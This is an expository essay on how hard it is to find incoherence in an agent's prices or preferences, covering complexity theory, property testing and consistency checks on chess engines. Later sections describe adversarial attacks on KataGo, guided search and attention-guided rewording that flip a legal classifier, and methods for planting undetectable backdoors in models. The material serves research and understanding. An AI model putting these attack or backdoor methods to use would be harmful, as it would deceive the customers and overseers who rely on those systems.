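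The obvious certificate that prices are incoherent is a Dutch book. It is short enough to write down, since it never needs more bets than there are claims. But checking it means confirming that it makes a profit in every outcome, and there may be too many outcomes to go through. In Lingamneni's example, a single outcome in which every bet loses proves that the bets are not a Dutch book, so the buyer must rule out all such outcomes to prove that they are one.

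Sometimes a short argument shows that a set of bets is certain to win. With a ring of claims, for example, it is enough to notice that the claims cannot all be true. But if every set of incoherent prices had a short proof of its incoherence, every tautology would have a short proof too, which most computer scientists doubt. So an exploiter can hold bets that are certain to win and have no practical way to know it.

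An auctioneer who matches bets between traders faces the same difficulty. To avoid all risk, the auctioneer must find a set of orders that together cannot lose them money in any outcome. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) report in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that for bets on arbitrary combinations of events, this matching problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as recognizing tautologies. It is harder still if the auctioneer must accept each order whole or not at all.

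Without a certificate, an exploiter has to treat a Dutch book as a gamble. Some may accept that, but they lose the guarantee that distinguishes a Dutch book from an ordinary bet with good odds.

### A large margin without a known proof

The profit in such a case need not be tiny. One example is random 3-SAT, which uses a list of random clauses that each join three statements or their negations with "or", such as "$x$ or not-$y$ or $z$". A clause is false only if all three of its parts are false, so if coin tosses decide which statements are true, each clause has a probability of 7/8.

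When there are few clauses per statement, all the clauses can almost always be true together. Parisi, in *On the probabilistic approach to the random satisfiability problem*, says this holds up to about 4.267 clauses per statement, based on heuristic methods from physics. Just above that ratio, nearly all the clauses can still be true together, so an agent who prices each one at 1 is incoherent, but only by a small margin.

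The margin increases with the number of clauses per statement. With 10,000 statements and 400,000 random clauses, or 40 per statement, there is almost certainly no choice of truth values that makes 15/16 of the clauses true, by the same counting argument as for random parity equations. An exploiter who sells the agent a ticket on every clause at a price of 1 then has a guaranteed profit of at least 1/16 per unit of stake. As more clauses are added, the margin approaches 1/8, which it cannot exceed because a price of 7/8 for every clause is coherent.

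Gaussian elimination doesn't help here, because clauses joined by "or" don't cancel when combined. Small sets of clauses don't help either, since in a large enough system they are $k$-locally coherent. In 2002, the computer scientist Uriel Feige proposed that any efficient method that recognizes most of these random lists as contradictory will also wrongly reject some list whose clauses can all be true. His hypothesis covers any fixed number of clauses per statement, however large. It is unproven, and proving it would also prove that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. As with parity equations, efficient methods exist once the number of clauses is well above $n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the number of statements.

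A certificate matters much more if the agent has a little doubt than if its prices are exactly 1. At a price of 1, the exploiter receives a dollar for each ticket and never pays out more than a dollar, so they cannot lose before fees. Suppose instead that the agent prices each of the 400,000 clauses at 0.97. If the clauses are random, selling one ticket on each guarantees a profit of at least 13,000 dollars. But if someone wrote the list so that all the clauses can be true together, and they all turn out to be true, the exploiter loses 12,000 dollars. As with the doubtful parity equations, the exploiter needs to know where the list came from.

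### Checking every small set

An exploiter may instead settle for finding small exploits. For a fixed size $k$, the number of sets to check grows roughly as the number of claims to the power $k$, which is polynomial. Each set has at most $2^k$ combinations of truth values, so a small linear program can check it. If the exploiter could check a million sets per second, searching 1,000 claims would take:

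| Claims in each set | Number of sets | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | Half a second |
| 3 | About 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | Under three minutes |
| 5 | About 8.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | About 95 days |
| 10 | About 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Over 8 billion years |

A million computers working together would cut the search for sets of five to about eight seconds, but sets of ten would still take more than 8,000 years. A polynomial-time search can therefore still take too long to be practical. Searching pairs and triples takes almost no computation, though, so an agent whose incoherence lies in three prices can't assume that nobody will find it.

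These times assume that the exploiter can easily tell which combinations of truth values are possible. That is reasonable for claims about a few simple statements, but it fails if one claim is complicated enough, as with the unproved theorem priced at half its stake. Lingamneni's simplest reduction uses a single bet on such a claim, a long logical formula. He calls the result "somewhat cheap" because an arbitrarily complicated formula might confuse anyone, so he goes on to use combinations of only three statements.

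### How solvers do in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are far easier. Finger and De Bona tested this for coherence checking on random problems with 150 statements. Each problem gave probabilities for 12 of the statements and required a list of random clauses to be certain. As they added clauses, the problems went from almost always coherent to almost always incoherent. Half were coherent at around 3.9 clauses per statement. Solving time rose sharply near that point and was low on either side.

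Away from the peak, their program could handle larger problems. It found a coherent distribution for one with 400 statements, 400 clauses and 50 probabilities in 0.76 seconds, and took 29.4 seconds to show that one with 200 statements, 800 clauses and 100 probabilities was incoherent. Both problems have far too many atoms to list, so the number of atoms can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

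This pattern is called a phase transition. A plausible explanation is that with few clauses there are many ways to satisfy them, and with many clauses contradictions appear early in the search. But *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that for NP-complete problems the peak in solving time has no theoretical explanation. The peak also depends on the method. When Finger and De Bona ran an older linear-programming approach on a set of smaller problems, it was much slower and showed no phase transition.

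The figure of 3.9 may not apply to a real agent, because people's opinions are not random clauses. *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems* (2013) found that more realistic satisfiability problems also have phase transitions, but at significantly different points. Fast times for a few hundred statements also don't show how the time grows for larger problems. *Phase transitions and all that* describes an argument that a standard family of solvers, which try truth values and backtrack when they reach a contradiction, needs exponential time on random problems slightly above the threshold.

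Betting markets provide a more realistic test. An automated market maker is a program that quotes a price for every bet and raises the price of whatever traders buy. Chen and colleagues proved that computing exact prices for the most popular type is #P-hard, even if traders may only bet on claims of the form "A or B". A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, which seems to be much harder than finding one.

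Market operators can avoid this computation by running separate markets for related bets, but the prices may then be incoherent. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the 2010 American college basketball tournament. Duke and Cornell would have met in the fifth round if both had reached it, so at most one of them could win five or more games. If separate markets priced "at least five wins" at 0.55 for Duke and 0.50 for Cornell, a trader could sell one ticket on each, receive 1.05 and pay out at most 1.

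The tournament had 63 games, so it had 2<sup>63</sup> possible outcomes, or about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets from a prediction market that Yahoo had run on it. To find incoherence in its own prices, their market maker first checked a list of simple inequalities, such as one relating the chances of two teams to the chance that one wins more games than the other. It then searched for the nearest coherent prices with an integer-programming solver, which is general-purpose software for optimization problems with yes-or-no choices. The solver supplied one possible tournament result at a time, much like the search in the example of the three friends.

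Kroer and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each full search. The first search to finish did so only after 45 of the 63 games had been settled, which left 18 games and at most 262,144 outcomes, few enough for a computer to list. So the experiment doesn't show that the solver could make prices fully coherent across the 2<sup>63</sup> outcomes the market started with. They ran the experiment on a standard workstation and expected longer searches and better hardware to handle larger problems.

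However, this market maker was trying to remove every Dutch book. An exploiter has an easier task because it needs only one that is worth the trouble. Whenever prices broke one of the simple inequalities, a Dutch book was easy to compute, and the market maker could check those inequalities from the first day. But these checks missed a lot. Once the full searches began to finish, they improved the accuracy of the market's forecasts by a median of 38% over the simple checks alone.

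### Which agents the difficulty protects

If NP-complete problems can't be solved efficiently, every efficient method for checking coherence gives the wrong answer, or no answer, for some sets of prices. But a particular agent's prices may not be among them. An agent could have opinions about thousands of intricately related claims and still make a simple, easy-to-find mistake about three of them.

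Lingamneni argues that the worst case matters anyway, because a malicious opponent can look for exactly the problems on which a person's rules of thumb fail. In his example, the opponent chooses which bets to offer and the person must decide which to accept. But when an exploiter searches for incoherence in an agent's prices, the agent supplies the problem. Most agents don't arrange their opinions to make them hard to check, and the exploiter can skip the difficult parts.

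The difficulty of finding incoherence protects an agent more if the agent has already corrected the easy mistakes. If it has checked all pairs and triples of claims and run a good solver on the rest, an exploiter with the same methods and computing power will miss whatever incoherence remains. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, similarly requires an agent to withstand only exploiters whose strategies can be computed efficiently. An exploiter with a better method, or with much more computing power than the agent, could still find what the agent overlooked.

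## Random and guided search for rare violations

An exploiter who can't compute the best Dutch book, or can't list all of the agent's preferences, can still test small sets of claims or options at random in search of an incoherent one. If a fraction $c$ of the possible tests reveals a violation, finding one takes $1/c$ tests on average. The chance that $m$ random tests all miss is $(1-c)^m$, or roughly $e^{-cm}$, so the exploiter has about a 37% chance of finding nothing in the first $1/c$ tests. To be 95% sure of finding a violation, they need about $3/c$ tests.

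By the same formula, an agent that passes 1,000 random tests probably has a violation rate below 0.3%, because at that rate only 5% of such runs would find no violations. But even at a rate of 0.2%, an exploiter who could run a million tests would find about 2,000 violations.

### One reversed pair among 1,000 options

Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 options from best to worst and prefers the higher option in every pair except one. In that pair, the agent prefers the lower option, and 100 other options rank between the two. Each of those 100 forms a preference cycle with the pair, because the agent prefers the higher option to the middle one, the middle one to the lower one, and the lower one to the higher one. An option outside the gap forms no cycle with the pair, since it ranks above both or below both. So exactly 100 of the 166,167,000 possible triples are cyclic.

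An exploiter who picks triples at random needs about 1.7 million tries on average to find a violation. At three comparisons per triple, that is about 5 million questions, although there are only 499,500 pairs to ask about. The exploiter keeps repeating questions because each pair belongs to 998 triples.

Sorting the options first avoids this. A standard method such as merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons and produces an order in which the agent prefers each option to the next. The exploiter then goes through the remaining pairs. If the agent prefers the later option in any of them, that pair closes a cycle with the options in between, and the exploiter can shorten the cycle to three options with a few more questions. The whole search takes at most 499,500 comparisons, however close together the reversed pair is:

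| Options between the reversed pair | Cyclic triples | Random triples needed on average | Comparisons in those triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 166 million | 499 million |
| 10 | 10 | 16.6 million | 50 million |
| 100 | 100 | 1.66 million | 5 million |
| 998 | 998 | 166,500 | 499,500 |

No method can do much better if the reversed pair could be anywhere. Until the exploiter asks about that pair, every answer fits a coherent ranking and gives no hint of where to look. On average, the exploiter must check about half of the pairs.

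Frequent violations take far less searching to find. If an agent answered every comparison by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible sets of answers for each triple would be cyclic, so one random triple in four would allow a money pump.

### What property testing proves about cycles

For agents between the extremes of one reversed pair and preferences set by coin toss, the effort needed to find a violation depends on how many preferences are at fault and how they are arranged. Property testing is the branch of computer science concerned with how few queries a test needs to distinguish an object that has some property from one that would need many changes to have it. Here the object is a directed graph, with the options as points and an arrow from one option to another if the agent would swap the first for the second. The agent is coherent if the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of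 arrows leads back to its start.

*Testing Properties of Directed Graphs* (Bender and Ron, 2002) began this line of work with a test for dense graphs, in which the agent has a preference about most pairs. The test draws a random sample of options, compares all the pairs in the sample and looks for a cycle. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons would have to change to make the agent coherent, the number of queries grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of options. So if a tenth of the comparisons would have to change, detecting the incoherence takes no more queries with a billion options than with a thousand. For the single reversed pair, however, $\varepsilon$ is about one in 500,000, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 250 billion, far more than the roughly 500,000 queries needed to check every pair.

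Cycles are much harder to detect in sparse graphs, in which the agent would swap each option for only a few others. Suppose the exploiter can name an option and learn what the agent would swap it for, but can't ask which options the agent would give up to get it. Bender and Ron proved that testing for cycles among $n$ options then takes at least on the order of $n^{1/3}$ queries, and that finding a cycle, as an exploiter must, takes at least on the order of $n^{1/2}$. In 2022, Chen, Randolph, Servedio and Sun raised the bound for finding a cycle to roughly $n^{5/9}$.

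Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, prove a much stronger bound. For every exponent $c$ below 1, there is a fixed level of incoherence at which any test needs at least on the order of $n^c$ queries. With a million options and an exponent of 0.9, that is about 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. The exploiter would have to look at a large share of the options even though the agent's incoherence is widespread. It is still unknown whether, at a fixed level of incoherence, some test can succeed by looking at a share of the options that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

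The hard cases in these proofs keep all the cycles in a hidden core. Each option in the core has some arrows to other options in the core and some to a region without cycles, from which no arrow returns. If half of the arrows lead out, an exploiter who starts in the core and follows ten random arrows will still be there only about once in 1,000 tries. Yoshida (2026) explains in *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* that the exploiter may see nothing but branching paths for a long time, although the graph is far from acyclic. Czumaj and colleagues use a core without short cycles and surround it with a hierarchy of acyclic regions that are hard to tell apart from the levels below them.

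Yoshida claims that finding a cycle takes at least about $n^{2/3}$ queries and that detecting whether one exists takes at least about $n^{1/2}$. Czumaj and colleagues could not verify the proofs, and they describe a simple method that finds cycles in Yoshida's hard cases for the first bound with about $n^{1/2}$ queries. Their own lower bound has an exponent that can be arbitrarily close to 1, which makes both claims largely redundant.

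Short cycles are easy to find by random search if there are many of them. Suppose the agent would swap each option for at most five others, and removing all cycles of three would require deleting at least 1% of the maximum possible number of arrows. Then at least 1% of the options lie on such a cycle. The exploiter can pick an option at random and follow every chain of three swaps from it, which takes at most 31 queries. By repeating this, they find a cycle within 3,100 queries on average, however many options there are. *Property-Testing in Sparse Directed Graphs* (Hellweg and Sohler, 2013) gives tests for any fixed pattern of arrows in which the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of options.

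If an agent ranks every pair of options and its preferences contain a cycle, they also contain a cycle of three. These proofs use long cycles with no shorter ones, so they apply only to agents that rank few pairs. Even then, the preferences must be arranged in a very particular way, and nobody has shown that real agents' preferences are arranged like this.

### Rare violations in a chess engine

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how often violations occur in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela evaluates each position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human can say whether a particular evaluation is right, but a beginner can see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. If Leela evaluates two such positions differently, at least one of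 the evaluations is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues used four such checks. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two sides' pieces leaves the prospects of the player to move unchanged. If a player has only one legal move, making it changes nothing. And the value of a position should stay almost the same after the engine's own recommended move. The first check used 200,000 artificial positions, and each of the others used 400,000 positions from master-level games. This is how often Leela's evaluations differed by more than various thresholds:

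| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Swapping sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% | None |

These figures describe Leela as it was in 2023, but they show how steeply the amount of searching needed can rise with the size of the violation. Random testing found a difference above 0.05 in about one in five rotated or reflected positions. Finding a difference above 0.5 took about 1,100 positions, or nearly 9,000 evaluations, because each test compared a position with seven transformed versions. When the sides were swapped, 400,000 tests found no difference above 0.75, so differences that large probably occur in fewer than one in 130,000 positions.

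We can compare these differences with a Dutch book by using the evaluations to price a ticket that pays 1 if perfect play wins the position, 0.5 if it draws and 0 if it loses. Two evaluations that differ by 0.5 then give prices that differ by 0.25 for the same ticket. Someone who bought half a ticket at the lower price and sold half at the higher one would gain 0.125 for certain. Leela does not trade such tickets, so the violations harm it only when they lead to bad moves, as they sometimes do. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated its chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to zero after that move.

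Leela becomes more consistent when it searches more. Fluri and colleagues repeated the check on recommended moves with different numbers of nodes, roughly the positions the engine examines before answering. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the share of differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. Eight times as much search therefore cut the failures by a factor of only about 3 to 7.

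Deeper search protects the agent more when the exploiter has to supply the computation. An exploiter who runs their own copy of the engine must run more tests and search deeper in each one, so finding each failure takes about 24 to 53 times as much computation. If the exploiter can send positions to someone else's engine for free, they need only 3 to 6.6 times as many queries.

Researchers have found similar problems in Stockfish, another leading engine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Martin and others, who found that each position has a search depth beyond which Stockfish's inconsistencies disappear. This is compatible with the results for Leela, since enough search may remove any particular failure, but an engine with limited time per move will still fail on other positions.

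Hu and colleagues also tested six general-purpose language models from late 2025 on chess, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rotated 500 positions without pawns by half a turn and counted how often a model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (the value of three pawns) of each other. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations this close for only 10.6% of the pairs, so a single random test would usually expose a failure. However, many of these failures occurred because the models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal, not because they gave conflicting evaluations.

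### Using small violations to find large ones

Random search treats every test as a fresh start. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It began with 1,000 random chess positions and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It then selected high-scoring positions, exchanged pieces between pairs of them and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to another square. After at most 20 rounds, it started again with new positions, until it had tested 50,000 in total. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the results were:

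| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found more of the large failures but fewer of the small ones, probably because much of its search was near positions where Leela had already failed badly. Fluri and colleagues report a gain of up to nine times, which fits the first run at the 0.75 threshold. That ratio is rough, since 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. Positions bred from the same parents also resemble each other, so the number of separate weaknesses may not have risen ninefold. This resemblance doesn't matter to an exploiter who wants only one large violation.

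This kind of search works only if small violations tend to lie near large ones. Leela's evaluations are numbers, so the algorithm can start from a position where they differ by 0.2 and look for larger differences nearby. In the example with a single reversed pair among 1,000 options, every other answer is coherent, so a genetic algorithm would have no smaller violation to start from and would do no better than chance.

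An exploiter may also use the system's internals to guide the search. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involves a human rights violation. For each of 500 cases, they reworded one of the listed facts without changing its meaning. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier's verdict changed only in cases where its estimated probability of a violation was already close to 50%. When they picked the fact with the most attention from the classifier, the verdict changed in 50% of the cases where it had been "no violation" and in 7% of those where it had been "violation".

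Choosing the fact this way requires access to the classifier's internals. Someone without that access could reword the facts one at a time, using one query per fact. The guidance saves a modest amount of work here, but in a system with millions of possible inputs, the search might be infeasible without it.

A system with few inputs has less room for such violations. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and created ten altered criminal records for each. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The researchers attribute this fairly low rate to the small number of facts in each record, which lets the model follow simple rules. The same model was far less consistent when forecasting future events.

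Fluri and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, violations may become so rare that only guided search can find them, and they say it is unclear whether even guided search can find the important ones efficiently. Trying every candidate would eventually find any violation that is easy to check, but this could take far too long for a large system.

### What it cost to beat Go engines

The best measurements of how much effort guided search takes against a very strong system come from the board game Go. The search problem is similar to finding a Dutch book, since the attacker must find a rare and serious weakness in a system that almost never shows one in normal play. But a player with perfectly coherent beliefs can still lose at Go because those beliefs are wrong, and an attacker who wins 97% of games does not have the guaranteed profit of a Dutch book.

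Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. A guided search needs partial successes to learn from, and an untrained network would lose nearly every game against the full engine. They therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

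Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 20.4 days to train on one V100 graphics card, about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the protected version of KataGo. The second adversary took 2,223 days of computing, which they estimate is roughly 14% of what KataGo's training took. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far the engine searches), where KataGo plays much better than the best humans. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary plays Go so badly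 that amateurs can beat it.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the adversary found it, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. An exploiter may therefore need to search only once, and others may be able to use the result without searching.

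Training an opponent to beat a system can take a lot of computation for an exploiter who only wants to see whether a weakness exists. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes a method called MADRID that takes less. It needs no training and instead searches for situations in which the system plays badly. It uses quality-diversity search, a relative of the genetic algorithm that tries to keep a varied collection of good results, and it works with different kinds of systems.

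KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training, and the adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 days of computing. After that, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, again with a version of the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. In the other, they built a Go engine with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. New adversaries beat all three:

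| Defence | Adversary's computation, as a share of the engine's | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
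| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The share in the first row is lower than the original 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computation behind KataGo. The 467% in the last row includes the 2,223 days already spent on the original ring adversary. Adapting that adversary to the new engine took about 409 more days, less than the 563 days it took to train the engine itself.

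The defences did make some attacks harder. The separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the engine searched with 4,096 visits instead of 512, and training the adversary further did not help. Wang and colleagues had also found that attacks needed more computation for each gain in win rate after KataGo trained on attack positions. They thought that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical.

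Training an engine to resist a known attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round defence, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computation as the training against them. An engine trained only on known attacks remains vulnerable to new ones, as KataGo did. To protect it in advance, its developer would also have to search for new attacks.

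## Losses that need no search by the exploiter

The difficulty of finding an incoherence protects an agent only if someone has to search for it before the agent can lose. An exploiter who writes a problem already knows the answer, and one who accepts some risk can bet without a proof. Some agents, while trying to do well, find loops that leave them worse off. An agent may also run into a money pump by accident, though this is usually very unlikely.

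### An exploiter who sets the problem

Multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of 7019 and 5683, whose product is 39,888,977. A computer can factor a number this small at once. But anyone can multiply two larger primes to make a 1,000-digit number, and no ordinary computer could factor it in a plausible amount of time.

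An exploiter can turn this into a bet by publishing the product and asking an agent to price four tickets on the last digit of the smaller factor. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Since 39,888,977 ends in 7, its two factors must end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, but any of the four digits could belong to the smaller one. An agent who can't factor the number might reasonably price each ticket at 0.25. The exploiter knows the smaller factor is 5683, so they buy the ticket on 3 for 0.25 and collect 1, a profit of 0.75.

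This exploiter only has to choose two primes and multiply them, which takes a computer very little time even if the primes have hundreds of digits. Someone betting on an unproved theorem would need to find a proof to choose a side. The exploiter can also settle the bet easily by revealing the factors, which anyone can check.

Arora and colleagues describe a financial contract that works similarly. It contains a 1,000-digit number and pays one dollar only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. Suppose the number is the product of two primes and ends in 7. Forecasters agree that the rate has a 40% chance of rounding to 3 and no chance of rounding to 1, 7 or 9. The contract is then worth 40 cents if the prime factors end in 3 and 9, and nothing if they end in 1 and 7. A buyer who thinks both cases equally likely would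 value it at 20 cents, but the seller knows which case it is and has an incentive to sell the worthless version.

### Incoherence or ignorance

An agent who prices each of the four digits at 0.25 is incoherent by the usual standard. Arithmetic allows only the answer 3, so the ticket on 3 pays in every outcome and should cost the full stake. The standard requires certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, however hard it is to prove, and philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

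In a 1967 passage quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of probability, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage concludes that some departures from the theory are inevitable and "some even laudable".

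One response is to measure how incoherent an agent is, as *How to apply Rates of Incoherence* does, instead of only asking whether it is coherent. But a measure like the margin can be harsh on an agent whose incoherence is hard to find. The agent in the factoring bet has a margin of 0.75, compared with 0.0111 for the language model in the stock example, even though the language model failed at simple addition and the agent only failed to factor a large number.

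The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, also in 1967, under which agents must respect logical facts only when they know them. The possible outcomes are then the ones the agent has not yet ruled out. There are four before the exploiter reveals the factors, so four prices of 0.25 are coherent. Afterwards there is only one, and the agent must change the prices.

The boundary between incoherence and ignorance is not sharp. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right triangle, 20 and 21 centimetres, but has not worked out the third. A bookmaker who has computed that it is 29 centimetres can win money from the agent. A bookmaker who secretly knows that a racehorse is lame can also win money, but nobody would call the losing bettor irrational. The agent with the triangle, however, already had the information needed to work out the third side. The same is true of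 the 1,000-digit number, except that the computation would take far too long.

This distinction affects what the agent can do about the loss, but not the size of the loss. An agent who has broken the addition rule can correct the prices, but the agent in the factoring bet has no better prices to switch to. Any four prices that add up to 1 must include one of 0.25 or less, and the exploiter would gain at least as much if the digit with that price were the answer.

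The agent can refuse the bet, or buy only at a very low price and sell only at a very high one. The agent can also treat the offer as evidence, since a stranger who has just published a number and wants to bet on the digit 3 probably knows something. If the exploiter came back with a new number every day and won ten times in a row, the probability of doing so by luck would be about one in a million. An agent who learns from losses should stop betting well before that, which limits how much the exploiter can win.

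### Bad loans hidden among good ones

Arora and colleagues mainly study derivatives of the kind central to the financial crisis of 2007–09. A seller bundles many loans into pools and sells products whose payments depend on how many loans in each pool default. In their simplest model, every loan belongs to a class of similar loans. In some classes, called "lemons", every loan defaults, while loans in the other classes default half the time. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there are.

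Each product pays a fixed amount unless defaults in its pool exceed a threshold. If the seller assigns loans to pools at random, the lemons spread out and do little damage. If the seller concentrates them, the same loans can produce many more failures. Suppose there are ten pools of 100 loans, a product fails when more than 60 of its loans default, and 20 of the 1,000 loans are lemons:

| Where the lemons are | Chance that a product fails | Expected failures among ten products |
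|---|---|---|
| Two in each pool | About 2.7% for each | About 0.27 |
| All 20 in one pool | About 46% for that one, 1.8% for each of the others | About 0.61 |

Expected failures more than double because 20 lemons push one pool close to its threshold. The other nine products were already so unlikely to fail that removing two lemons from each hardly lowers their risk.

In Arora and colleagues' model, buyers can see which loans are in every pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering by checking whether any possible set of lemon classes is over-represented in some group of products. Random pools almost never show such a pattern. But with 1,000 classes, 20 of them lemons, the buyer would have about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> sets to check.

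Computer scientists know of no practical shortcut. The task is equivalent to finding an unusually dense group of connections hidden in a large network, which they believe is intractable. Under assumptions that Arora and colleagues consider reasonable, a seller can plant the lemons so that no buyer with realistic computing power can tell the pools from random ones. With such buyers, derivatives can increase the cost of the seller's private knowledge, which they are supposed to reduce and would reduce if buyers had unlimited computing power.

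The buyers are partly ignorant, because no amount of computation would tell them which classes are lemons. But with enough computation, they could work out from public records whether the seller tampered with the pools. The seller does not need to do this search because it chose the arrangement.

This result shows that sellers could tamper with derivatives, but not that any of them did. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the tampering even after the loans default, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their theory hard to test against historical data. They also show that, in their simple setting, derivatives can be designed to resist tampering.

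### Faults planted in the agent

An exploiter who supplies the agent can plant a weakness in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest trainer, paid to train a customer's classifier, could add a backdoor to any model. The backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and no efficient test of the model's answers would reveal it. The method relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key.

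For certain learning methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the model's weights and the training data. The trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

If such a model set insurance prices, the person with the key might obtain two very different prices for almost identical applications. This violation would resemble the chess engine's different evaluations of a position and its rotated copy. The person who planted it would not need to search for it. Random search would almost never find it, and guided search would have no smaller violations to follow.

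These proofs don't cover every kind of backdoor. Attackers can also plant one by adding corrupted examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates that method from the cryptographic kind, as its title states. Customers may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, a subject on which Goldwasser and three other computer scientists published work in 2025.

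### Betting without a proof

An exploiter who didn't write the problem can still avoid the search by accepting a risk of loss. In the earlier example with 400,000 clauses priced at 0.97, selling them all almost certainly gains the exploiter at least 13,000 dollars if the clauses are random, but loses 12,000 dollars if someone wrote them so that all are true. On these figures, selling is profitable on average if the list has more than a 48% chance of being random.

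The real odds are better than that, because the guaranteed 13,000 dollars assumes the truth values that are worst for the exploiter. If the clauses are random and unrelated to the facts, about seven eighths of them will be true, and the exploiter will gain about 38,000 dollars. With that gain, selling is profitable on average if the list has more than a 24% chance of being random.

The exploiter can also bet on whether the clauses are consistent. Take a list of 1,000 random clauses about 100 statements. By the same counting argument as for the parity equations, the probability that they can all be true together is at most:

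$$2^{100}\times\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1000}\;\approx\;10^{-28}$$

If an agent will pay 5 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if a set of clauses can all be true together, the exploiter can sell it without knowing a proof that they can't. Settling the bet doesn't require a proof either, if the agent has to produce truth values that satisfy every clause in order to collect. Anyone could check those values quickly.

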